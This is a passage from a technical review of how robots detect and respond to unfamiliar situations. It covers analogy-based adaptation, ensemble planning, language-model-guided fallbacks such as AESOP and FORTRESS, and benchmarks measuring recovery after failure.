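In *Adapting by Analogy*, Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy (2025) replace the robot's observation with familiar ones that a person helps to choose. They assume that a robot trained to pick up pens may already have a suitable movement for a pencil, even if its policy fails on the pencil.

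When the robot's observation is unfamiliar, the system searches the training demonstrations for moments when the arm was in a similar position. A person gives a hint from a set of templates, such as "match pencils with pens". Image software outlines the pencil in the current image and the pens in the retrieved images, then ranks those images by how closely the outlines overlap. The system averages the policy's internal features for the best matches and gives the policy that average in place of the current observation.

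One hint may not be enough, so the system groups the movements the policy would make in the retrieved scenes. If the movements still fall into several groups, it asks the person for another hint.

The team tested a robot arm on two tasks: sweeping recyclable and organic rubbish in different directions, and putting a pen or marker in a cup. Each condition had ten runs. With new objects, such as tortilla chips to sweep or a battery to put in the cup, the method raised success by 76 percentage points on both tasks. With a black cloth on the table, it raised success on the cup task from zero to 90%. Matching scenes automatically by visual features did much worse with new objects, reaching at most 37% on the sweeping task and zero on the cup task.

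A hint can supply information that isn't in the image. Even a clear image of a tortilla chip doesn't show which way this household wants it swept, but a person can tell the robot. This is an advantage over brightening an image, but it takes a good deal of the person's attention. The robot asked for an average of 5.2 hints per run with chips, and 3.8 even with crumpled paper, which was in its training data. Each run lasted only about 80 steps, so someone has to stay nearby.

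The method also assumes that only the objects and the background colour have changed, and that the training data contains a suitable movement. In a dark kitchen, the software would have nothing to outline. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that new objects can require new movements, and suggest that the robot then ask for a demonstration.

### Changing the policy

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, left the input alone and changed how a car chose its plan. Their method, robust imitative planning, trains several networks on the same expert driving. Each network k estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a plan y in scene x, written q_k(y|x). One version of the method chooses the plan with the best worst-case score:

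y\* = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y|x)

A further term favours plans that reach the destination. Suppose three networks give log scores of −1, −1 and −9 to cutting across a roundabout, and −4, −5 and −4 to following its edge. The cautious version compares the worst scores, −9 and −5, and follows the edge. A second version compares the averages and would cut across.

The team trained the networks in one simulated town and tested them on kinds of road that the town did not have. The table shows the share of successful trips.

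| Unfamiliar road | Single network | Average of several | Worst case of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Using several networks clearly helped, but more than half of the trips through roundabouts still failed. Choosing plans cautiously can't help if no network gives a good plan a high score.

An adaptive version, AdaRIP, measures how much the networks disagree about the chosen plan. If the variance of their scores passes a threshold, the car hands control to an expert, records what the expert does and learns from it. In the experiments, the expert was the simulator's own autopilot. Success on the hardest roads rose as the car collected more demonstrations and those roads became familiar. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and may forget what it learned earlier.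 They also point out that mapping unfamiliar inputs to familiar ones is not guaranteed to work under arbitrary shifts, whereas an expert's demonstrations add information about the new situation.

Later work has tried to reduce the need for an expert. Test-time adaptation adjusts parts of a network using only the new images, without labels. Baek and colleagues compared three such methods with Lens. On one set of photographs, a small classifier was right 39.2% of the time with automatic exposure. The adaptation methods lowered this to between 31% and 34%, while Lens raised it to 73.8%. On a harder set, the adaptation methods raised accuracy from 13.1% to between 16% and 20%, and Lens raised it to 34.6%. The adaptation methods were older and fairly simple, but the results fit the example of the dark kitchen, since adjusting a network can't recover detail that the camera never recorded.

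Other researchers prepare or retrain the policy before it works in the new conditions. *GIFT* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method and shows a robot completing tasks in unfamiliar lighting, although those demonstrations are only qualitative. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026) builds tolerance to lighting into the policy's features, so the policy needs no adaptation when the light changes. Its tests include tasks in which the robot must use colour to decide what to do, an important check because a policy could also become tolerant of lighting by ignoring colour altogether.

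### Which changes need a diagnosis first?

The table shows what each change would do for the household robot under the two possible causes of its black image.

| Change | Lights off | Lens covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reach for the wall switch | Restores familiar light | Moves the arm blindly for no benefit |
| Switch on its own lamp | Probably helps | Usually changes nothing |
| Lengthen the exposure | Helps if some light remains | Rarely helps |
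| Brighten the image | Adds no information | Adds no information |
| Use a sensor that needs no light | Helps if the policy can use it | Helps if the policy can use it |
| Train on the new images | Helps only if they show enough | Teaches the policy to act without seeing |

The robot should know the cause before it reaches for the switch or retrains its policy, because a mistake could injure someone or damage a policy that worked. Changing to another sensor requires knowing which sensor has failed, though not why. Correcting an image requires a partial diagnosis, since removing noise won't sharpen a blurred image. SuperStAR makes that diagnosis from its three numbers, while Adapting by Analogy relies on a person to make it. Robust imitative planning needs no diagnosis, but it assumes that the sensors still show the road.

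As long as the robot is already standing somewhere safe, it can try its lamp and a longer exposure without first diagnosing why the image is black. It should judge the result by whether it can tell the counter from the floor, and could check this by moving its camera slightly to see whether their edges shift as expected. If the image stays black, the robot should stop adjusting the brightness and back out using its wheel counts.

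## Can a general-purpose AI model choose the response?

A longer exposure or a lamp helps a robot that can't see, but not a delivery drone that has a clear view of its burning landing roof. The drone's vision network may locate the landing pad perfectly, and its planner may find an easy path there. But if the drone's own data contain no burning roofs, nothing in its software treats flames as a reason not to land.

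Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, call this a semantic failure, because the danger depends on what the scene means for the task. Engineers can train a classifier to recognise burning roofs, but they can't list every such danger in advance.

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and a vision-language model is also trained on images. This training data includes many descriptions of fires, chemical spills and people on ladders, so a scene that is new to the robot may be common in the general-purpose model's training data. The household robot that finds a cup full of paintbrushes has no training example to follow, but a language model could plausibly generate an instruction not to put the cup in the dishwasher.

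### A quick comparison and a slower answer

Sinha and colleagues built this idea into a system called AESOP, which begins with a fast OOD detector. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and a template turns the list into a short text about the scene and the robot's task. A small language model then converts the text into a list of numbers, e, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, so AESOP compares e with the embeddings eᵢ of the robot's past observations:

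s = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the closest past observation has a cosine of 0.84, the anomaly score is −0.84. With a threshold of −0.90, that score is high enough to trigger the alarm. AESOP sets the threshold by scoring each past observation against the rest and taking the 95th percentile of those scores.

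The fast detector identified unusual scenes more accurately than a much larger model did. On written descriptions of scenes for an air taxi, it was right 93% of the time using a model with only 110 million parameters. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, was right 75% of the time when it answered immediately and 86% when it reasoned step by step. Sinha and colleagues attribute the difference to the detector's access to the robot's past observations. On the drone's own computer, listing the objects and computing the embedding took about a twentieth of a second.

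When an alarm goes off, the system queries a larger language model. The prompt describes the robot (here, a delivery drone), its task and the scene, and lists the available fallbacks, such as landing in a field. The model either picks a fallback or dismisses the alarm as harmless, in which case the drone resumes its delivery.

The drone can't freeze in mid-air while it waits, so AESOP's planner extends Fallback-Safe MPC, the method that always keeps a route to a safe recovery set. AESOP plans several such routes, each to a different set. All of them share their first step with the nominal plan. They also share a longer stretch with each other:

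uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for k = 0, 1, …, K

Here uᵢ(k) is the drone's action at step k of fallback plan i, and K is the longest time the reply should take. With a field to its left and a car park to its right, the drone has to stay where it can reach both until the reply arrives. This usually means slowing down.

The team simulated 500 flights, with a dangerous anomaly appearing after one to four seconds. The drone could land in either of two fields, on a rooftop or in a car park, and the language model took up to 1.5 seconds to reply with a choice. In all 500 flights, AESOP reached the landing place the model chose. A version of Fallback-Safe MPC that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and a planner that looked for an escape only after the reply succeeded in 15%. With both of these methods, the drone kept flying normally while it waited, and the chosen landing place was often out of reach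 when the reply arrived.

### How far does a drone fly while it waits?

The limit of 1.5 seconds came from an earlier study of a flying robot that queried GPT-4. When Sinha and colleagues measured the delay from their own drone's computer in 2024, GPT-4 took an average of 18.88 seconds to reason step by step. In one of their simulated flights, the drone averaged about 2.5 metres a second. At that speed, it would cover

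2.5 × 18.88 ≈ 47 metres

before the reply arrived. The 500 test flights were somewhat slower, with a limit of 1.5 metres a second in each direction, but their plans reached only four seconds ahead. AESOP could use a longer plan, but it would then have to keep every fallback within reach for about 19 seconds, and the drone would probably spend most of that time hovering.

For flights with a real drone, the team used the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.1 seconds on average to reply. They sent it 500 trial queries and set K to 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of the reply times. About one reply in twenty would therefore be late, although none was late during the flights. They also kept the drone below 1 metre a second.

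The faster model had worse judgement. The table shows how well the 2024 models separated dangerous anomalies from harmless ones in the air-taxi scenes.

| Model (2024) | Dangers caught | Harmless anomalies treated as dangers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% | 28% | 77% |
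| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% | 90% |

GPT-4 got a perfect score on an easier test with objects on a warehouse conveyor belt. GPT-3.5 Turbo also caught every danger, but even with step-by-step reasoning it flagged 52% of the harmless anomalies.

The real drone nevertheless made sensible choices in its demonstrations. When another drone occupied its landing box, it diverted to a second box, and when both boxes were occupied, it went to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the alarm, but the language model dismissed the alarm and the drone landed as planned. These flights show that the parts work together, but they were too few to measure how often the model chooses well.

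Later models make better judgements in the same amount of time. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language models, several at more than one level of reasoning effort, on 40 harbour scenes photographed from a small autonomous boat. The scenes contained a flag warning of divers, a person in the water, a fire or a restrictive sign. The team added the fires and signs with an image generator. Another AI model scored each description from 0 to 1 for recognising the hazard, explaining why it mattered and proposing a sensible action. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.83 in 5.7 seconds, while GPT-5 at its highest effort averaged 0.87 in 59.2 seconds.

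| Model | Average reply time | Distance covered at 2.5 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 3.1 s | 8 m |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 18.9 s | 47 m |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 5.7 s | 14 m |
| GPT-5, highest effort (2025) | 59.2 s | 148 m |

All of these models are now old, and reply times change with every release. But more than fifty extra seconds of reasoning improved the results very little on this test, and that matters for a robot. A slow boat that can hold its position may be able to wait that long anyway, but a drone over a road can't.

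### Preparing the answers before the alarm

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that avoids most of the wait by querying the slow models during normal operation. FORTRESS still relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm, but by then it has prepared most of what it needs.

Engineers first write general descriptions of places to retreat to, such as "empty flat roofs". During ordinary flight, a vision-language model marks matching places in the camera image, and the system stores their coordinates. Another model lists kinds of failure that could occur in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

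FORTRESS then needs a quick way to tell which places are dangerous. For each kind of failure φ, it measures how far a description of a place is from the name of that failure:

d = 1 − cos(e, e_φ)

Here e is the embedding of the description and e_φ is the embedding of the failure's name. The system sets a threshold using descriptions of scenes known to be safe. Suppose 95% of them are at least 0.30 from "high temperature". A roof with flames and smoke, at a distance of 0.18, is closer to that phrase than nearly all the safe scenes, so FORTRESS marks it as a hazard.

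FORTRESS can also detect dangerous combinations. In a test with a four-legged robot in a room under construction, it accepted a person and a ladder separately. It marked a person standing on a ladder as a hazard because the description was close to "worker injury", even though its data contained no accidents of that kind.

When the alarm sounds, a planner grows a tree of possible paths from the robot's position and discards any that come too close to a hazard. If it can't find a safe path to one of the stored places, it tries another. The queries to the large models take about 4 to 16 seconds each, but they are finished before the alarm sounds. On the drone's computer, the hazard check took 0.011 seconds and the planner 1.28 seconds. A drone flying at 2.5 metres a second would cover about 3 metres in that time.

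Ganai and colleagues compared the hazard check with asking a reasoning model on the spot whether a scene was safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe scenes accepted.

| Test | FORTRESS, best embedding model | Best model asked on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Boat (written scenes) | 97% | 83% |
| Road vehicle (written scenes) | 90% | 86% |
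| Four-legged robot (real data) | 90% | 87% |

FORTRESS's lead depends on its embedding model, and no single model did best everywhere. The one that scored 97% on the boat scenes scored only 73% on the real robot, while the best one for the robot scored 72% on the boat. A developer would need examples of hazards to know which to use. On the real robot, FORTRESS caught only 82% of the hazards. OpenAI's o4-mini caught all of them when asked on the spot, but it rejected 30% of the safe scenes and took 2.7 seconds. If the robot can wait that long and a needless detour does little harm, o4-mini may be the better choice.

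In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe path to a roof more than 90% of the time. A planner based on AESOP did worse because it did not account for what the objects along the way were, and it sometimes took the drone close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. Another method kept 4 metres away from every object, even harmless ones, and often found no path. Ganai and colleagues also gave a real drone a choice of five model roofs, and it landed on a roof garden rather than on a roof that was burning, one under construction or one with parked vehicles.

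Stored answers can go out of date, since people may walk onto a roof that was empty a minute ago. FORTRESS partly handles this by rechecking for hazards when it plans, but it depends on an object detector that is less reliable at long range. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Engineers still write the descriptions of retreats by hand, and the retreats must be stationary places, so a car couldn't use the system to merge into a lane of traffic. The zone around each hazard stays the same size even in wind or on a slippery surface. FORTRESS also aims to prevent failures and doesn't help a robot that is already failing.

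### Choosing a correction the robot has practised

AESOP and FORTRESS keep the drone safe but leave the parcel undelivered unless the alarm turns out to be harmless. *ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model to choose a recovery. Its one-armed robot uses a vision-language-action model to sort vegetables, throw away drink cans and pack a toolbox.

Most of the work happens in simulation. The vision-language model reviews failed attempts, identifies what went wrong, such as broccoli in the wrong bowl, and selects the measures of progress that matter for the repair. A fixed program turns the selection into a reward, and reinforcement learning trains a small corrective policy for that kind of failure. The program switches on each part of the reward only when it applies. For example, the robot gets no credit for moving the broccoli towards the right dish until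 it is holding the broccoli.

On the real robot, the action is

a = a_b + βa_r

where a_b comes from the original policy and a_r from the corrective one. The vision-language model looks at five images taken 15 seconds apart. If it recognises a failure from its catalogue with enough confidence, β is 1 and the matching correction applies. Otherwise β is 0 and the original policy continues alone.

This raised the real robot's average success rate across the three tasks from 27% to 62%, with 20 attempts at each task. A single corrective policy trained on all the measures of progress at once did not improve on the original 27%, so choosing a specific correction seems to matter, not just the extra training.

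Hu and colleagues then replaced some of the objects with unfamiliar ones.

| Change | Original policy | With ReCoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Pumpkin replaced by tomato | 0% | 50% |
| Drink can replaced by a taller one | 30% | 70% |
| Cable replaced by tape | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 10.0% | 53.3% |

That is 32 successes in 60 attempts instead of 6, but only the objects were unfamiliar. The robot had already practised recovering from these kinds of failure, and if it meets a new kind, it carries on. To add a new kind to the catalogue, Hu and colleagues must first reproduce it in simulation and train another policy. ReCoVLA would therefore need a separate fallback for something like a dark kitchen.

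The model also makes mistakes when choosing among known failures. On the real robot, it named the right one in 84.6% of 117 cases, choosing only among the failures possible in the current task. It mostly confused similar failures, such as a can dropped on the table and one dropped on the floor, but these mistakes can still trigger the wrong correction.

Collecting and training on failures takes a lot of work. *Fail-RAG* (2026) avoids training a specialized model by retrieving relevant information for a general-purpose one, which identifies the failure and suggests a likely cause. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) instead trains a fallback into the robot's own policy. It found that several policies that avoided a prohibited task from the beginning still finished it when they took over partway through. After training on many stages of the task, the robot held its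 position instead, and it didn't drop anything in the recorded tests. Training the fallback into the policy removes the wait for an outside model, but someone has to decide in advance which tasks to prohibit.

### A perfectly executed wrong choice

AESOP succeeded in 500 flights out of 500, but success meant only that the drone reached the place the language model chose, whether or not that choice was right. If the model had chosen a burning roof, the planner would have flown the drone there on time and the flight would have counted as a success.

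The proof behind AESOP has the same scope. It assumes that at least one fallback is available at the start and that the reply arrives within K steps. Under these assumptions, the drone stays within its physical limits and always has at least one fallback. If the model chooses a fallback, the drone reaches it within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the length of the plan in steps. With four-second plans and steps of a tenth of a second, that is 4.1 seconds. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model will have several fallbacks to choose from, although it usually did in the experiments.

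The proof also assumes that the drone moves exactly as its equations predict, whereas Fallback-Safe MPC allows for wind. The equations left out the upward push from air deflected off the landing box. On the real drone, this push and a gap in the position tracking caused a slight jump before landing.

A similar theorem in FORTRESS shows that the robot will avoid every region marked as hazardous if the planner finds a path and the robot follows it closely enough. The theorem can't establish that the system marked the right regions. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness of the model's choices needs further analysis, and they also leave open what the robot should do if the reply is late.

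### Can the robot tell when the model is wrong?

A language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In the boat tests, some replies recommended slowing down or keeping clear even though the model had not identified the diver flag or the person in the water. That advice might be harmless, but it would suggest to an operator that the model had interpreted the scene correctly.

A numerical confidence score doesn't necessarily help. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models on 34,912 frames recorded by robots moving among people and obstacles. The models had to label each frame safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73%, mostly from safe frames, and no model in any configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. One model,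 InternVL, was often more confident when it was wrong. In some camera-only tests, the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was about −0.5.

These results are bad, though not quite as bad as 1.06% suggests. If a model called an unsafe frame "potentially unsafe", the robot could still slow down in time. The most accurate model, Qwen, also tended to be more confident when it was right. ReCoVLA's rule of acting only on confident answers could work with such a model, but developers would have to test their model first.

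Another possible safeguard is to query the model several times. Christensen and colleagues query it three times and hold the boat's position if no answer gets a majority. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, and all wrong answers agreed, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. But a model that mistakes a small flag for a buoy will probably make the same mistake all three times.

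The models also handle physical quantities poorly. Advice such as "land in the car park" is unsafe if the drone's path there crosses a group of people. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes an attempt to use AESOP's detector on a robotic crane. The language model had trouble telling the crane's raw joint readings apart, so the researchers had to translate speeds into phrases such as "very slow" and "fast".

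AESOP and FORTRESS handle part of this problem well by having a conventional planner deal with speed and distance, while the general-purpose model only interprets the scene. This works for dangers that are easy to describe in words, such as a burning roof, but less well when the danger depends on a quantity, such as how close a pedestrian is or how slippery the floor has become. The task in Farooq and colleagues' study depended heavily on distances, which may partly explain why the models did so badly.

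### When the scene is unfamiliar to the model too

A general-purpose model is trained on far more data than the robot, but that data doesn't cover everything. Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP's fast detector on a simulated car that encountered stop signs printed on billboards. The object detector, trained on photographs, sometimes described the simulator's genuine stop signs as pictures of stop signs. The best version of AESOP's detector was right 70% of the time with these raw descriptions and 94% of the time after the team corrected them by hand.

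Another version compared the images directly instead of using descriptions. It raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary views when its past observations covered the same routes, but on 57% when the routes were new and the scenery was different, though not dangerous.

People can also cause such errors deliberately. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that target robot models by changing an image's brightness, altering a patch of it or adding the word "Stop" to the scene.

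Still, a model can be useful without being reliable everywhere, as long as it tends to be right where the robot's own networks fail. That is plausible for an unusual object in a clear image, but much less so when the image is black. In the dark kitchen, a language model could help only by using other evidence. If its input showed that it was nine in the evening and that the image went black as the robot crossed the doorway, it might reasonably infer that the light was off.

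### Would a fixed rule do better?

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a fixed list of responses instead of asking a language model to choose one. When no acceptable action is left, the robot works through the list in the same order every time: stop, reverse to a recent state with acceptable actions, search again for a plan, and call a person. Engineers can test each step in advance. The paper also recommends that developers report how often the robot uses the list, since a robot that avoids accidents only by stopping constantly isn't much use.

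The boat experiment compares models against fixed rules. Christensen and colleagues drew numbered paths on each of the 40 harbour images, all of which kept the boat on open water, and asked at least 11 people which were acceptable. A path met the standard if at least 60% of them accepted it. The best model, GPT-5 at low effort, chose such a path in 68% of the scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always taking the path furthest to the right. With 40 scenes, however, the margins of error overlap, and the model took 16 seconds to choose. Choosing a particular path was much harder for the models than describing the hazard.

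Whether the improvement is worth the errors depends on how bad a missed danger would be. Suppose a drone's detector raises 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are dangerous. With the scores from the air-taxi test, GPT-4 reasoning step by step would catch 89 of the dangers, miss 11 and order 90 needless fallbacks. A drone that always fell back would miss nothing but abandon 900 deliveries for no reason. If each fallback is safe and has a loss of 1, and each missed danger has a loss of M, the totals are

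179 + 11M with the model, and 1,000 with the fixed rule

The model is better only if M is below about 75. M could be that low if the danger is a puddle that would soak the parcel, but not if the drone might land on someone. A more accurate model would raise this limit, and a detector with fewer false alarms would lower it, because the model would have fewer needless fallbacks to prevent.

A robot can also start with the fixed rule and let the model change it. Christensen and colleagues' boat holds its position if the model doesn't respond in time, and a person can take over with a joystick at any time. This is sensible where waiting is safe, but it isn't enough beside a burning ship, where the boat has to move before the model or a person has had time to respond.

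## How well do robots recover today?

Whether a fixed rule or a language model chooses the response, the robot has to carry it out. The household robot may correctly decide to put the cup down but then drop it. Detection scores, such as AUROC and the share of failures a monitor catches, don't measure whether the response succeeds, because a team can calculate them without the robot responding at all.

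### From the alarm to the outcome

Suppose a detector raises a timely alarm in 95% of the cases where something goes wrong. The robot then chooses the right response 90% of the time and carries it out successfully 64% of the time. These numbers are invented. The share of problems that end well is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.64 ≈ 0.55

A perfect detector would raise this only to 0.58, while improving the last figure to 0.80 would raise it to 0.68.

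Multiplying the rates assumes that each was measured only on cases that passed the previous stage. The rates often come from separate tests, so the product can be wrong. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with rates of 1, 1 and 0.98, and half are hard, with rates of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30. The averages are still 0.95, 0.90 and 0.64, and their product is about 55%. But the robot recovers from 98% of the easy problems and about 22% of the hard ones, which is 60% overall. The true figure is higher than the product because the same hard cases lower the rate at every stage. It would be lower than the product if the detector mostly missed problems that were easy to fix.

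The calculation also counts every missed alarm and every wrong response as a failure, although a policy sometimes corrects its own mistake. If the policy did so in 40% of those cases, the total would rise from 0.55 to 0.61. The calculation doesn't include false alarms.

To measure recovery directly, researchers have to put robots in trouble and count how many recover. Two benchmarks from September 2026 do this with simulated robot arms, covering the last part of the chain from detection to recovery.

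### Taking over after a mistake

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,000 situations in which an attempt at a task has already gone wrong. Three people watched each recording and marked the point where the attempt had settled into failure, ignoring earlier slips that the robot had corrected. To test a policy, the simulator resets the task and replays the recorded actions up to that point. The policy then takes over with the original instruction and a full new time limit.

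Replaying the actions gives every policy the same situation. The team discarded any situation where the replay left the gripper or an object more than 2 millimetres from its original position.

Half of the situations use tasks from RoboTwin, a collection for two-armed robots, and half use tasks from LIBERO, a collection for single-armed robots. Each half has 800 situations for training and 200 for testing. All the RoboTwin situations come from failures of four of the tested policies. Policies rarely fail on LIBERO, so only 42 of its 200 test situations came from failures. The team created another 127 by adding random errors to a policy's movements during the first 150 steps, and a person created the remaining 31 by steering the arm into trouble.

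The table gives the share of attempts in which each policy completed the task.

| Tasks | Policy | From a normal start | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| LIBERO | Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| LIBERO | Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| LIBERO | UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| LIBERO | Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| LIBERO | π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | 83.75% | 59.50% |
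| RoboTwin | X-VLA | 54.33% | 49.83% |
| RoboTwin | Fast-WAM | 81.00% | 49.33% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA | 64.33% | 43.20% |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 42.67% | 33.03% |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 34.50% | 32.60% |

Every policy did worse after a mistake, and a high score from normal starts did not reliably predict recovery. On LIBERO, UnifoLM scored highest from normal starts but recovered in fewer than half of its attempts. π0.5 recovered most often, although it ranked fourth from normal starts. Its recovery rate was 74.3% on tasks about spatial relations, 67.0% on tasks with different goals, and 60.7% on both tasks with different objects and longer tasks with several steps.

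These rates don't estimate how often a robot in use would recover. The team first had four policies try each situation five times, and kept only the situations where between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. This removed the easiest and hardest situations, so the rates were bound to fall somewhere in the middle.

The policies were especially bad at recovering from their own failures. On RoboTwin, the four policies that supplied the situations recovered from only 15% to 20% of the ones they had caused, while the best other policy in each case recovered from 58% to 70%. Part of this gap comes from how the situations were selected, because the team kept only mistakes that the original policy had failed to correct the first time. The gap still suggests that switching to a different policy may help a robot in trouble more than trying again with the same one.

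The comparison between policies is also slightly unfair, because SmolVLA caused 83 of the 200 RoboTwin test situations, while LingBot-VA, which did best, caused none. SmolVLA recovered in 33% of all its attempts, but in 44% of those that began with another policy's mistake.

Recovery also depended on the kind of mistake. LingBot-VA recovered in 86% of attempts when the arm was badly placed and had to approach an object again, but in only 22% when the poor position arose while the robot was placing an object. Fast-WAM recovered in 65% of those placing attempts. Picking the best of the six policies for each situation after seeing the results would give a recovery rate of 95.6% on RoboTwin and 91.8% on LIBERO. A robot can't choose with hindsight, and taking the best of six results also counts lucky successes, but at least one existing policy could recover in nearly all of these situations.

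### Mistakes that need more than another try

In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted failures into four levels by what the robot must do to recover. They ran six policies on LIBERO's 130 tasks and collected 2,178 situations from the failures. A vision-language model found the moment of failure in each video and assigned a level, and people checked its labels.

- At level 1, the robot can simply repeat the action, as when it misses an object that hasn't moved.
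- At level 2, it must change the action, for example by grasping a fallen carton from another direction.
- At level 3, it must first restore the object it needs, such as a bowl that a failed grasp has pushed out of place.
- At level 4, it must deal with something else that is now in the way.

Each policy tried every situation ten times. Before each attempt, the simulator restored the failed state and moved every loose object by up to 2 centimetres in each horizontal direction. The gripper started open in five attempts and closed in the other five, so the robot sometimes had to open it first. An attempt lasted at most 520 steps, or 26 seconds.

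The next table shows the best result that any of the six policies achieved at each level.

| Tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 40.8% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Different objects | 56.4% | 41.9% | 35.2% | 12.2% |
| Different goals | 56.9% | 41.8% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| LIBERO-100 (100 varied tasks) | 39.4% | 20.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |

Even repeating an action failed about half the time or more, and no policy succeeded at level 4 on the largest group of tasks. The individual figures need some caution because the higher levels contain fewer situations, and because two policies, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, have identical results in seven of the sixteen combinations of task and level. These matches are an unlikely coincidence and may be a copying error, but the overall decline in success is too large for such an error to explain.

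The videos suggest why the higher levels are hard. After missing a bowl, one robot carried its empty gripper to the plate as if it were holding the bowl. Another had to fetch a wine bottle from behind a bowl. It reached for the bottle without moving the bowl first, hit the bowl, and left the objects in a worse position.

Liu and colleagues also found that the policies' average success rate fell after the failure, from 38.3% to 5.0% on the tasks with different objects and from 26.2% to 0.3% on LIBERO-100. A robot that keeps trying the wrong thing can therefore make a small problem much worse, which is a good reason to raise an alarm early.

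Robots also recover better when they take in new images more often. Recovery got worse as the number of actions the policies carried out between images rose from 4 to 32. At 20 actions a second, that increase means the robot acts without new information for 1.6 seconds instead of 0.2.

Training on recoveries helped only slightly. Four people steered the simulated arm through 3,184 successful recoveries, and the team added these to the training data of two policies. The average recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. Success from normal starts changed by less than one percentage point for both. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve because it already succeeded 97.1% of the time, but GR00T N1.5 had started at 86.5%. Training on recoveries from recorded failures evidently did little to help GR00T N1.5 with the mistakes it made in ordinary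 attempts.

### Where the two benchmarks agree

Both benchmarks show that success from normal starts doesn't predict recovery. In LIBERO-Recover, Wan2-Policy beat GR00T N1.5 by 14.4 percentage points on LIBERO-100 from normal starts but trailed it by 5 points after failures. Both benchmarks also suggest that going back to an earlier state makes recovery easier. When Li and colleagues started π0.5 from 30 steps before the marked point, its success rate on LIBERO rose from 64.4% to 74.0%.

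Reported recovery rates differ. The LIBERO results in RoboRecover range from 38% to 64%, while the two policies that Liu and colleagues retrained averaged 18% and 23% before retraining. Much of the difference probably comes from how the situations were selected, because Liu and colleagues kept those that almost every policy failed. They also started half of the attempts with the gripper closed. They trained all six policies in a common framework, so their π0 is not the released π0 model.

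The benchmarks also give different impressions of world-action models, policies that learn partly by predicting how a scene will change. Three of these models, Fast-WAM, Cosmos-Policy and LingBot-VA, did fairly well in the first benchmark. In the second, the two world-action models usually did worse than the best of the other policies. Liu and colleagues point out that these two models' recovery rates varied less from task to task, but that doesn't show they recover well, because the rates of a policy that failed every task wouldn't vary at all.

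### Do better policies still need a detector?

A policy that detects and corrects its own mistakes might not need a separate detector, and the results give this idea some support. π0.5 recovered in 64.4% of the LIBERO attempts without any alarm. That is 26.6 points more than the earlier π0, although π0.5 was only 9 points better from normal starts. If later policies keep improving at this rate, they will handle many mistakes that now require a special recovery method.

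But neither benchmark shows that a policy that is good at its task will also recover well. UnifoLM is the clearest counterexample, and even π0.5 recovered in only 32.6% of attempts on RoboTwin. Both benchmarks used policies that outside researchers could run or train, so the results may not reflect the best systems inside companies.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a detector helps. They trained a vision-language model to judge from each image whether the attempt had gone wrong. At its first alarm, either the simulator went back 30 steps, or a second policy controlled the arm for 30 steps before handing it back to π0.5. This second policy had learned from successful recoveries by other policies.

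| Response on LIBERO | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 64.4% |
| Second policy, immediately | 71.2% |
| Second policy, after an alarm | 75.5% |
| Go back 30 steps, immediately | 74.0% |
| Go back 30 steps, after an alarm | 77.0% |

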